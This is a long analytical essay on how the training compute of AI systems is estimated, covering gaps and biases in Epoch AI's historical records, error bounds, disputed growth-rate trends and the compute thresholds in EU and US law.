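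| Processors | Task | Peak per processor (operations per second) | 34 hours at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 second-generation TPUs | adjusting the weights | 4.5 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| 5,000 first-generation TPUs | playing the games | 9.2 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^22 |

The listed figure matches the 64 TPUs alone, so it almost certainly leaves out the computation used to play the games. Including it gives about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, roughly 150 times as many. Most of these were operations on 8-bit integers, which the first-generation TPU was built for, so a strict count of floating-point operations would exclude them. The count used here for older systems includes integer operations.

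The 30% is also a guess for the 5,000 TPUs, but we can check whether they were busy. Silver and colleagues report 21 million games of Go and 0.2 seconds of thinking time per move. If each TPU worked on one move at a time, 5,000 of them could make about 3.1 billion moves in 34 hours, or 146 per game. That is a plausible length for a game of Go, so the TPUs were probably playing almost continuously. At full speed they could have performed at most 5.6 × 10^22 operations, so the estimate can't be too low by much more than a factor of three.

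AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, presents the same problem. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that choosing one move in self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP used to train the network on that move. They argue that self-play should count as training compute, because the games depended on the state of the network at the time and would lose much of their value for training a different one.

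Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind reported training its largest version on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. At 10^11 FLOP per position, this comes to 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP, so the entry appears to cover only the weight adjustments. OpenAI must have included the self-play in its 2018 analysis, because it estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times AlexNet's training compute, or about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. With Epoch AI's figure, the increase would be about 1,400-fold.

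## How much of the historical record is missing

Every system discussed so far except Google's production translator has a listed compute figure that someone can check, but about half of the early systems in Epoch AI's table have no such figure. The table's newest entry is from September 2025, and its rows seem to be the models that Epoch AI classes as notable. The selection rule is close to that of the original 2022 dataset. It requires that someone has trained the model and that the model is notable. One way to qualify as notable is through citations. Epoch AI's documentation now requires more than 5,000, although another page of its website still gives 1,000.

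A row-by-row count up to the end of 2012 gives these totals:

| Period | Entries | With training compute | With number of processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 9 | 4 (44%) | 0 |
| 1960s | 10 | 6 (60%) | 0 |
| 1970s | 2 | 1 (50%) | 0 |
| 1980s | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0 |
| 1990s | 34 | 21 (62%) | 0 |
| 2000s | 48 | 18 (38%) | 6 (13%) |
| 2010–2012 | 34 | 18 (53%) | 7 (21%) |
| Total | 157 | 80 (51%) | 13 (8%) |

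Of the 41 entries for 1950 to 1989, 23 (56%) have a compute figure. Some systems have several entries. NETtalk, for example, has two for 1987, one for each dataset it was trained on.

Age doesn't explain the gaps, since the 2000s have the lowest share of entries with a compute figure. A rough sorting of that decade's entries suggests that the type of method matters more. Of the 24 neural networks, 14 (58%) have a figure, which is close to the share for the 1980s and 1990s. The other 24 entries use different methods, and only 4 of them have a figure. These 24 include eight recommendation systems, most of them from teams competing for the Netflix Prize, and several methods for finding features in images. The standard formula for counting operations doesn't fit most of these methods, so each would need its own calculation.

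The hardware column is even emptier. Its earliest number is for a language model from January 2005, which was trained on a single processor. Some papers do report hardware that the column leaves out. AlexNet's entry has no number of processors, although its paper names two GPUs, and neither does the entry for Bengio's 2003 neural language model, although its paper reports 40 CPUs. The 8% therefore understates how often the hardware is known.

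The wider database has gaps too. Of its 3,731 models, most of them recent, 38% have a compute figure, 23% a processor count and 15% a training time, according to Epoch AI. These shares aren't directly comparable with the table's, because the wider database includes many models that aren't notable. Epoch AI's compute graph doesn't show these gaps, because it includes only models with a compute estimate.

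### Landmark systems without a figure

The blanks include some of the best-known systems in the field: SNARC, MADALINE, Kohonen's network, the Hopfield network, Q-learning and support vector machines. The table marks all of them "NA" without giving reasons. Some may be impossible to estimate, while for others the work may not have been done. How each system learned gives some indication of which explanation applies.

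The hardest case is SNARC, which Marvin Minsky built in 1951 or early 1952 to imitate a rat learning a maze. Akst's *Machine, Learning, 1951* describes a machine about the size of a grand piano, with 40 artificial neurons wired together through a plugboard. Each neuron had a control like a volume knob that set the probability that it would pass on a signal, and a capacitor that held a charge for a few seconds after the neuron fired. When the operator rewarded the machine, the knobs of the neurons that had recently fired turned to make them more likely to fire again.

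SNARC's lack of digital arithmetic doesn't by itself rule out an estimate, since Shannon's Theseus did no arithmetic either and has one. One could count each turn of a knob in SNARC as an operation. A reward could turn at most 40 knobs, so 10 rewards would give up to 400 operations and 1,000 rewards up to 40,000. The estimate depends almost entirely on the number of rewards, which is the sort of detail least likely to survive. According to Machine Learning Times, it is unclear even how Minsky and his colleague Dean Edmonds followed the machine's output.

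It is also hard to say what would count as one training run. Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* quotes an account in which an accident in the electronics let the machine simulate two or three rats in the same maze. The builders never corrected the fault. If the rats shared the same neurons, each one's rewards changed the behaviour of the others.

Training compute is much easier to estimate for the 1982 Hopfield network, which stores patterns and recalls them from incomplete versions. It has no training run in the modern sense, because a formula sets its weights directly from the patterns. For each pair of units, the computer multiplies their two values in a pattern and adds the product to the weight between them. For example, a network of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, so storing 15 patterns takes 74,250 multiply-adds, or about 150,000 FLOP. Estimating the figure for a historical experiment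 requires only its number of units and patterns.

MADALINE, built at Stanford in 1962, has no training-compute estimate, but it combined several copies of ADALINE, which has one. ADALINE needed 4 FLOP per weight for each example, including 2 to change the weight. MADALINE changed only some of its weights, and only after a wrong answer, so it must have needed between 2 and 4 FLOP per weight for each example. Anyone who found the number of weights and examples could estimate its compute to within a factor of two without knowing how many mistakes it made.

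Kohonen's 1981 network, a self-organising map, arranges its units on a grid so that similar inputs activate neighbouring units. For each input, the computer finds the unit whose weights are closest and moves the weights of that unit and its neighbours towards the input. The search takes about 3 FLOP per weight, and the adjustment takes up to 3 more. Training compute can be estimated for this kind of network, since the table has figures for two systems from the 1990s that use self-organising maps. The 1981 network probably has no figure because the number of inputs shown during training is unknown, though perhaps nobody has looked for it.

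Q-learning is a method for learning from rewards, and its 1989 entry doesn't name a particular program, so an estimator would first have to choose one of the original experiments. The method keeps a number for each action in each situation and revises one of these numbers after every step, so the estimator would also have to find out how many steps the experiment ran.

Support vector machines, which date from 1995, separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Finding that boundary means solving an optimisation problem. The number of operations depends on both the data and the program, and can differ greatly between programs that reach the same boundary. Training compute is therefore hard to estimate when the original code is lost, whereas for an ordinary neural network a description of the design is usually enough. Running a modern program on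 the original data would give the operation count only for that program.

Of the six systems, only SNARC seems impossible to estimate without new documents. An estimate for the Hopfield network requires two numbers that a paper would normally report. For the other four, an estimate depends on whether the papers, theses or technical reports give the length of training.

Other blanks also look like calculations that nobody has done. The table has two entries from October 1990 for SexNet, a system that classified faces as male or female. It gives a figure for the network that compressed the images but not for the one that classified them. For the 2012 experiments with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, it gives figures for three datasets and leaves the fourth blank. The papers may omit details needed for the missing figures, but the estimators clearly understood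 the methods.

### Which systems the record favours

The 157 entries are a selection from an unknown number of systems. Epoch AI's database inherited three biases that Sevilla and colleagues describe in their original dataset.

The dataset favours systems described in academic publications, because less information is available about commercial ones. The companies in the early part of the table appear mostly through research laboratories that published their work, such as those of IBM and AT&T. Products are less well covered. For example, there is no figure for Science Applications International Corporation's 1989 baggage detector or YouTube's 2010 recommendation system. Sometimes the information exists but is confidential. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which sets out the company's calculations, mentions authors who could not publicly reveal details missing from their papers.

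Secrecy would affect military systems in the same way, because those that stayed classified would leave no paper for a compiler to find. The armed forces paid for some of the work in the table, including SNARC, which received money from the US Office of Naval Research.

The dataset also favours work in English. Sevilla and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, since most scientific research appears in English, but that argument is weaker for the Cold War than for recent decades. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Kyiv, published a method for training networks with several layers, which histories of neural networks now treat as a landmark. The dataset omits it, and none of the 157 entries lists a Soviet or Russian organisation. Only 12 entries date from the 1960s and 1970s, so a few missing ones could matter a great deal for that period.

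The third bias is towards systems that seem notable, which tend to be large, recent or both. Less-cited papers usually describe smaller experiments, and Sevilla and colleagues expect archives to have kept the older papers less consistently than the recent ones. Anyone who tried to correct the bias by adding obscure papers would therefore find many small experiments from recent years and few from the 1960s. The average for recent years would fall while the early average stayed about the same, so growth in compute would look slower than before, which could itself be a distortion.

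Two of Epoch AI's rules add to the effect. When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to include the version that used the most compute. It also includes systems that influenced later work even if other methods performed better at the time, and gives early neural networks as an example. A statistical method that worked well in 1975 but did not influence later work is less likely to be in the table. Epoch AI describes its coverage before 2010 as quite sparse, particularly outside deep learning.

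### What a complete entry leaves out

Even an entry with every field filled in normally covers only the final training run, not all the compute that a project used. Epoch AI's database has fields for fine-tuning, the number of epochs and the power drawn by the hardware, but none for failed runs, trial runs or repetitions. A researcher who found such information could record it only in the notes.

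The speed of early machines sets a rough limit on how much work is missing from the record. The zip-code network of 1989 took three days to train, so ten trial runs of the same length would have occupied the workstation for a month, and a hundred for most of a year. If a network trained in a few minutes, hundreds of versions could have been run in a week, and a typical paper would not reveal them.

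Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 Google project, illustrates how much compute trial runs can add. A program proposed designs for image-recognition networks, trained each one and used the results to propose better designs. OpenAI counted 12,800 networks, each trained for 50 epochs on 50,000 images. At 10 billion multiply-adds per image, each network took about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, and the full set took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

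Epoch AI lists 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP for the project, so its figure must include the search. If a researcher had tried the same 12,800 designs by hand and published the best, the usual rule would have counted only the last run. The rule therefore gives very different totals for similar amounts of computing, depending on whether a program or a person chose each trial. The table also lists a 2012 method for choosing training settings automatically, but gives no compute figure for it.

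### What could still be recovered

The most useful documents would be laboratory notebooks, theses and internal reports that give the length of training. According to Epoch AI's documentation, SNARC has no individual paper, and its existence is known from other sources. But History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine* cites a report by Minsky from Harvard's psychological laboratories, *A Neural-Analogue Calculator Based upon a Probability Model of Reinforcement*. If a copy survives and describes the experiments, it might give the number of rewards.

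The machine itself is probably gone. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, Minsky said he had lent it to students at Dartmouth. When he tried to get it back about ten years later, nobody could find it.

Rebuilding a system in code, as OpenAI did for some older results, can recover the number of operations per example even when the original program no longer exists. It can't recover how long the original trained if the paper omits it. A copy's total compute can also differ from the original's. Researchers at Oregon State University reimplemented NETtalk in 1990, and Epoch AI lists 3.6 × 10^10 FLOP for their version, about 30% more than it lists for the original. The copy's total would still be a useful estimate of the original's.

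The easiest gaps to fill are probably the more recent ones. Ten of the systems from the 2000s that lack a compute figure are neural networks, including the deep belief networks that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2006. Their papers are easy to obtain, and many of the people who trained them can still answer questions, whereas few of the researchers behind the systems of the 1950s and 1960s are still alive. Figures for all ten would raise the share of the decade's systems with a compute figure from 38% to 58%.

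## How large the errors are and what they do to the long-run trend

Epoch AI's table has a compute figure for 80 of its 157 early systems, and any of those figures could be wrong. The compilers of the main collections have all stated how far off they expect their estimates to be, but their bounds differ widely:

| Source | Estimates covered | Stated bound |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | systems from 2012 onwards | a factor of 2 to 3 |
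| OpenAI | systems before 2012 | an order of magnitude |
| Sevilla and colleagues | most systems from 1952 to 2022 | a factor of about 2 |
| Epoch AI | entries labelled "confident" | a factor of 3, for 90% of entries |
| Epoch AI | entries labelled "likely" | a factor of 10, for 90% of entries |
| Epoch AI | entries labelled "speculative" | a factor of 31, for 90% of entries |

### What the bounds rest on

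OpenAI presented its error bounds as aims. It considered an operation count quite accurate when the paper gave enough information, but thought an estimate from hardware and training time could easily be off by a factor of two, or occasionally more. For the older systems it aimed only for the right order of magnitude. That could mean an error of up to a factor of ten, or only about a factor of three if it means the nearest power of ten.

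Sevilla and colleagues had some evidence for their bound, because they had estimated a few systems by both methods. Epoch AI reports that the two estimates for a system never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. From this, Sevilla's team expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two. But one of the methods started from GPU time, so the comparisons almost certainly included no system from before researchers trained networks on GPUs. The bound still covers the whole dataset, including early systems such as ALVINN, for which OpenAI allowed an order of magnitude of error.

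The factor of two also excludes calculation mistakes, which Sevilla and colleagues list as a separate limitation. They say that outsiders had suggested few corrections since the data became public, which could mean that there were few mistakes or that few people had checked.

Epoch AI labels its estimates according to which facts are missing. A figure is "confident" if the developers reported it, or if the estimator only had to assume a value within a narrow range, such as a utilisation between 30% and 50%. Further ambiguity can make an estimate "likely", as with MedBERT, whose unreported number format could change the result fourfold. The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. A speculative figure of 10^20 FLOP has a range from about 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21, nearly a thousandfold.

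Each label describes the most uncertain of three values: training compute, parameter count and dataset size. An entry with a well-supported compute figure can therefore have a poor label if nobody knows how much data the developers used.

The error bounds given by Sevilla and colleagues and by Epoch AI are compatible for well-documented systems. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and 90% of confident estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value, then about 70% are within a factor of 2. The share falls to 38% for likely estimates and 26% for speculative ones. In a collection of confident and likely estimates, most would be within a factor of 2 if at least two-fifths were confident. The bounds are harder to reconcile for early systems because their papers leave out more.

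Two of the errors already described are at or beyond the edge of these ranges. The Transformer paper reported its own training compute, and such a figure would normally be labelled "confident", but it was about three times too high, at the edge of that range. The listed figure for the 1989 zip-code network appears to be 23 times too high, which is outside even the "likely" range. Such cases don't show that the ranges are wrong, because about eight of the 80 early figures should fall outside their range even if every label is right.

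A proper test would compare many estimates with figures that developers later confirmed. Developers seldom provide such figures, and when they do provide something, they may give only a limit. According to a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic corrected a writer in March 2025, saying that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, but did not give the actual figure.

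### How well the two methods agree

The best available evidence on accuracy comes from systems that someone has estimated both by counting operations and from hardware and training time. OpenAI published five such pairs, in petaflop/s-days:

| System | Operation count | Hardware and time | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
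| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.41 |

Seq2Seq was a Google translation network from 2014. The five systems differ in size by a factor of several thousand, and the two methods' estimates are within about 40% of each other for all five.

However, some of OpenAI's totals don't follow from its own inputs. For Seq2Seq, OpenAI multiplied 652 million words by 0.38 billion multiply-adds, 2, 3 and 7.5 epochs. The product is 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.13 petaflop/s-days instead of 0.085, which widens the gap between the methods from a factor of 1.09 to about 1.4. For VGG, the hardware inputs give 0.10 petaflop/s-days instead of 0.12, which almost closes the gap. After these corrections, the largest gap is still a factor of about 1.4, but it now occurs for two systems.

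The two methods also agree on Deep Speech 2 partly because OpenAI had inside knowledge. OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilisation unless it had more specific information, and for this system it assumed 50%. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the analysis, was also first author on the Deep Speech 2 paper. With 33%, the hardware estimate would have been about 0.16 petaflop/s-days, and the two methods would have differed by a factor of 1.9.

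Erben and colleagues report a larger comparison, of 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If this factor is always the larger estimate divided by the smaller, as their worked example suggests, it can't be less than 1. With that average and spread, at least one pair must then have differed by a factor of about 2.5 or more, which exceeds the maximum of two that the study quotes from earlier work.

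The study also reports an R² of 0.897 between the two sets of estimates, which means that one set accounts for 89.7% of the variation in the other. R² rises when the models cover a wider range of sizes, so it is a poor guide to the error in any one estimate.

Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, which reduces the typical difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18. But 1.18 is the distance from that mean to either estimate (the square root of 1.4), not to the true value, which could be higher or lower than both.

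### Errors that a comparison can't reveal

The two methods agree on OpenAI's five systems, which shows that they work when the inputs are known. But none of those systems dates from before 2012, and few early papers give enough detail to use both methods. The errors in early figures come mostly from missing inputs.

The error can be small when there are good records, as there are for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the shortcut's figure is about 6% lower.

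The gap is much larger than a factor of 1.4 for the early systems that allow some comparison. For both the zip-code network and Bengio's 2003 language model, the hardware-time estimate was about seven times the other available figure.

Two methods can also agree because they share an error. Someone who left AlphaZero's self-play out of both calculations could get two similar totals, each about 150 times lower than a total that included it, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

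Utilisation can link the methods even more closely. Developers of language models usually calculate it from the speed at which the system processed tokens:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (processors × peak FLOP/s)

When this value goes into the hardware-time formula, the processors and the peak speed cancel:

training compute = tokens per second × seconds × FLOP per token

Multiplying tokens per second by seconds gives the number of tokens, so the result is the operation count again. If the developers counted each multiply-add as one operation, their FLOP per token and reported utilisation would both be half their true values, and both methods would give half the right answer. Comparing the methods is informative only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as measurements on the hardware or experience with similar systems.

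### How errors combine

Most estimates have several uncertain inputs. Suppose that three inputs have typical errors of 1.5, 1.5 and 2 times, and that the errors are independent, so that the direction of one says nothing about the direction of the others. Because the inputs are multiplied together, their errors add on a logarithmic scale. The usual rule for independent errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

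| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Logarithms of 1.5, 1.5 and 2 | 0.176, 0.176, 0.301 |
| Sum of their squares | 0.153 |
| Square root | 0.391 |
| Combined factor (10^0.391) | about 2.5 |

If all three errors are in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 4.5. If the two smaller errors are in the opposite direction to the larger one, they almost cancel it, and the total is off by about 12%. The figure of 2.5 is a typical result between these extremes.

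The least certain input contributes most to the combined error, so someone with time to track down only one missing fact should start there. Finding the exact value of the input with the twofold error would reduce the combined error from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.8, while doing the same for one of the other inputs would reduce it only to 2.2.

Errors are often correlated. A researcher who overestimates a laboratory's budget will probably overestimate both the number of processors and their speed, and the two errors will compound. Other errors partly offset each other. For example, an estimator may assume a faster number format than the one actually used, but also assume the lower utilisation that goes with it.

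Random errors tend to average out across a dataset because each is as likely to be too high as too low. If each of 19 estimates had an independent error of a factor of 2, the error in their geometric mean would be a factor of about 1.17. Systematic errors push every estimate in the same direction, so adding more systems doesn't reduce them. If every estimate counted a multiply-add as one operation instead of two, the average would be half the true value.

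If every estimate is wrong by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected. Halving every estimate, for example, lowers the whole trend line but leaves its slope unchanged. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks over time, which could happen if estimators assumed a utilisation that was right for recent machines but too high for old ones.

### The trend from 1952 to 2010

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of training compute for 19 systems from before 2010. The line rises from 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and compute doubles along it every 21.3 months, with a 95% range of 17.0 to 29.3 months.

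They obtained the range with a bootstrap, which measures how much a result depends on the particular data. They created 1,000 artificial datasets by drawing systems at random from the original 19, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. To represent errors, they also multiplied each estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2. They then fitted a line to each dataset, and the range covers the middle 95% of the results.

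The effect of a larger error is easiest to see with a line drawn through the two end points. Compute grew by a factor of about 6.7 billion, or 32.6 doublings, and 58 years is 696 months, which gives 21.3 months per doubling. An error of ten times at one end adds or removes 3.3 doublings:

| Error in the 1952 value | Doubling time if the value was too high | Doubling time if the value was too low |
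|---|---|---|
| none | 21.3 months | 21.3 months |
| 10 times | 19.4 months | 23.8 months |
| 31 times | 18.5 months | 25.1 months |
| 1,000 times | 16.3 months | 30.7 months |

Of these errors, only the thousandfold one takes the doubling time outside the published range.

A fitted line is even less sensitive, because it uses all 19 systems. If they were evenly spaced in time, a tenfold error in the first would change the doubling time to 20.7 or 22.0 months. The earliest systems are actually sparse, so each has more influence than this. A 23-fold error in a system from 1989, near the middle of the period, would change the slope by about 1%.

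The published range is wide mainly because some teams used far more compute than others in the same year, which scatters the systems around the trend line. With the same even spacing, random errors of up to a factor of 2 would by themselves spread the doubling time only from about 20.8 to 21.9 months. Errors of up to a factor of 10 would spread it from about 19.6 to 23.4 months.

Other choices have similarly small effects. Extending the period to 2011 adds seven systems and gives a doubling time of 19.6 months. Using only the ten systems that set a new record for compute gives 19.9 months. Sevilla and colleagues write "roughly every 20 months" in their abstract and 18 months in their conclusion. OpenAI found a doubling time of about two years with its smaller sample.

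An error that drifts over time would matter more than a random one of the same size. Suppose estimates from the early 1950s were seven times too high, those from 2010 were right, and the error shrank steadily in between. The true doubling time would then be 19.6 months, which is still well within the published range.

This stability also means that the trend can't confirm individual estimates. Compute that doubles every 18 months grows about 800 times as much over 58 years as compute that doubles every 24 months. Both rates are close to Moore's law, so estimates can roughly match it and still contain very large errors.

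The match with Moore's law has also influenced later work. To project future training compute, Epoch AI needed a growth rate for the period before deep learning. It considered the error bars on its estimate too wide, so it averaged the estimate with the growth rate implied by a 20-month doubling time, reasoning that Moore's law was well established. The averaged rate may be sensible for a projection, but it is no longer independent evidence that early training compute followed Moore's law.

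Even with all these uncertainties, it is clear that growth accelerated around 2010. If compute had doubled every 5.7 months since 1952, as it did after 2012, it would have grown by a factor of about 10^37 by 2010. The estimates show growth of about 10^10, and no plausible error could explain a gap of 27 orders of magnitude.

### Doubling every 3.4 months or every 5.7

Over short periods, the choice of systems and dates affects the measured trend more than errors in the estimates do. OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, while Sevilla and colleagues found 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. Compute grows about 11.5-fold a year at the first rate and about 4.3-fold at the second. After five years, a projection using the first rate would be about 140 times higher than one using the second.

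Errors in the estimates can't easily explain the difference between doubling times of 3.4 and 5.7 months. AlexNet and AlphaZero, the first and last systems in OpenAI's sample, are 63 months apart. In that period, compute would double 18.5 times at the faster rate and 11 times at the slower one. The difference of 7.5 doublings is a factor of about 180, far more than the factor of 2 or 3 that OpenAI allowed for.

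Sevilla and colleagues list three differences between the analyses. They had more systems, covered a longer period, and separated a group of unusually large systems that began with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015. They argue that either the period or the separation is enough to explain the disagreement, and they tested this by dividing their own data:

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time in months (95% range) |
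|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | all | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | without the large-scale group | 24 | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) |
| September 2015 to December 2017 | large-scale group only | 7 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | all | 62 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | without the large-scale group | 47 | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) |
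| December 2017 to February 2022 | large-scale group only | 15 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | all | 93 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |

For OpenAI's period, their data give a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, even though they used twice as many systems and a different selection rule. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the difference in dates.

The doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either half because the trend lines for the two halves don't meet. The first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. A single line through all the data has to allow for that drop, so it is flatter than either. The drop occurs because the first half ends with several enormous game-playing systems and the second begins with many ordinary ones, not because developers suddenly had less compute.

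Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. The first is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The second is that large-scale systems split off from the main trend in late 2015, and OpenAI's sample mixed the two groups. Under the second interpretation, the main trend hardly changed, with a doubling time of 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and 4.2 months after it.

Mixing the groups could produce a figure like OpenAI's, as a rough calculation shows. At 4.5 months per doubling, the compute used by ordinary systems would double 14 times in 63 months. The large-scale systems used about 100 times as much compute, which adds another 6.6 doublings. A line from an ordinary system at the start to a large-scale one at the end would therefore show 20.6 doublings, or one every 3.1 months, and a one-off jump in spending would look like steady growth. OpenAI's selection rule made such a line more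 likely because it favoured results that "used a lot of compute for their time".

Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second interpretation for two reasons. First, a single fast trend did not continue. They cite Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Growth at OpenAI's rate would have multiplied compute several hundredfold in that time. Second, they think a sharp rise in funding explains the large systems. They quote an outside estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million, though they call such figures rough.

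The first reason is stronger, but it shows only that the fast trend ended, not that there were two separate groups. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale systems by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff that reproduced their selection. Other cutoffs gave similar growth rates, which is reassuring, but the researchers still said they were not confident in the distinction.

More data have supported a rate close to theirs. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* used 333 estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, and found that compute grew 4.1 times a year (90% range 3.7 to 4.6), doubling every 5.9 months. But the rate still depended on which models were included. For models that ranked among the ten largest when they appeared, compute grew 5.3 times a year, doubling every 5.0 months. For language models released since June 2017, it grew 9.5 times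 a year, doubling every 3.7 months. Epoch AI thinks language models grew so fast because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for the largest language models since 2020.

AlphaGo Master and its successor AlphaGo Zero used so much compute that including them makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI found that training compute for the largest models had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since about 2018 if the two systems were excluded, and 3.3 if they were included.

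The result also depends on how much of AlphaGo Zero's computation counts as training. A line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, 61 months later, gives a doubling every 3.4 months with OpenAI's figure and every 5.8 months with Epoch AI's current one, which is much lower and appears to leave out self-play. This choice changes the two-point growth rate by as much as the whole original disagreement, but it can't have caused that disagreement. The 2022 dataset must still have used a much higher figure, because its trend line for the large-scale systems reaches 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2017.

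## What the laws count and how much error they allow

Whether self-play counts as training changes AlphaGo Zero's figure about two-hundredfold. A historian can use either definition as long as readers know which one it is. A company comparing its model with a legal threshold has to use the definition in that law, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have chosen different ones:

| Rule | Quantity counted | Threshold | Legal effect | Measurement rule | Permitted error |
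|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | cumulative training compute | more than 10^25 FLOP | rebuttable presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities | none in the Act; guidelines accept any method | none in the Act; 30% of the reported estimate in the guidelines |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | compute that directly contributes to weight updates | more than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | indicates a general-purpose model | any method | 30% of the reported estimate |
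| EU guidelines, modified models | compute used for the modification | more than a third of the original model's | indicates that the modifier takes on a provider's duties | any method | 30% of the reported estimate |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | integer or floating-point operations used in training | more than 10^26 | developer had to report to the federal government | none | none stated |
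| California, SB 53 | integer or floating-point operations in the original run and later modifications | more than 10^26 | the model is a "frontier model" | none | none stated |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | same as California | more than 10^26 | same as California | none so far | none stated |

### The European thresholds

The AI Act's main compute threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If training such a model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk". The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

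As of 27 July 2026, the threshold had not changed since the Act came into force (European Commission, *Article 51*), although the EU had revised other parts of the Act. The Commission can adjust the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Erben and colleagues had recommended using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but a fixed threshold eventually covers more models than that as training runs grow.

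The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to measure training compute. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers set aside computing capacity before they start, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run. The first figure they declare is therefore usually a forecast. If the forecast is below the threshold, the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission yet but must keep track of the compute it uses. If it is above, the provider reports the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it made the estimate.

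The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will take into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the size of the declared figure matters even above 10^25.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

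The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes only from the guidelines and helps companies work out whether a model is general-purpose. A consultation draft had used 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The European Commission says it raised the number after deciding that several of its smaller examples, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

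The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) describe general-purpose models as having at least a billion parameters, and the Commission intended 10^23 FLOP to match that size. The Commission's eight examples show that the two match only loosely. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters comes to 1.3 × 10^23, above it, because its developers trained it on far more text. The threshold is only an indicator, so a model that exceeds it but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a versatile model below it can still count as general-purpose.

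### When an outsider's estimate has legal effect

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The modifying company may not know how much compute was used to train the original model. It then has to estimate the figure, and an error in the estimate changes the limit by the same factor. If the estimate is three times too high, the company will think it can use three times as much compute as it really can before the duties apply. This is the only rule under which an outsider's estimate, like those made for historical systems, can directly determine who has a legal duty.

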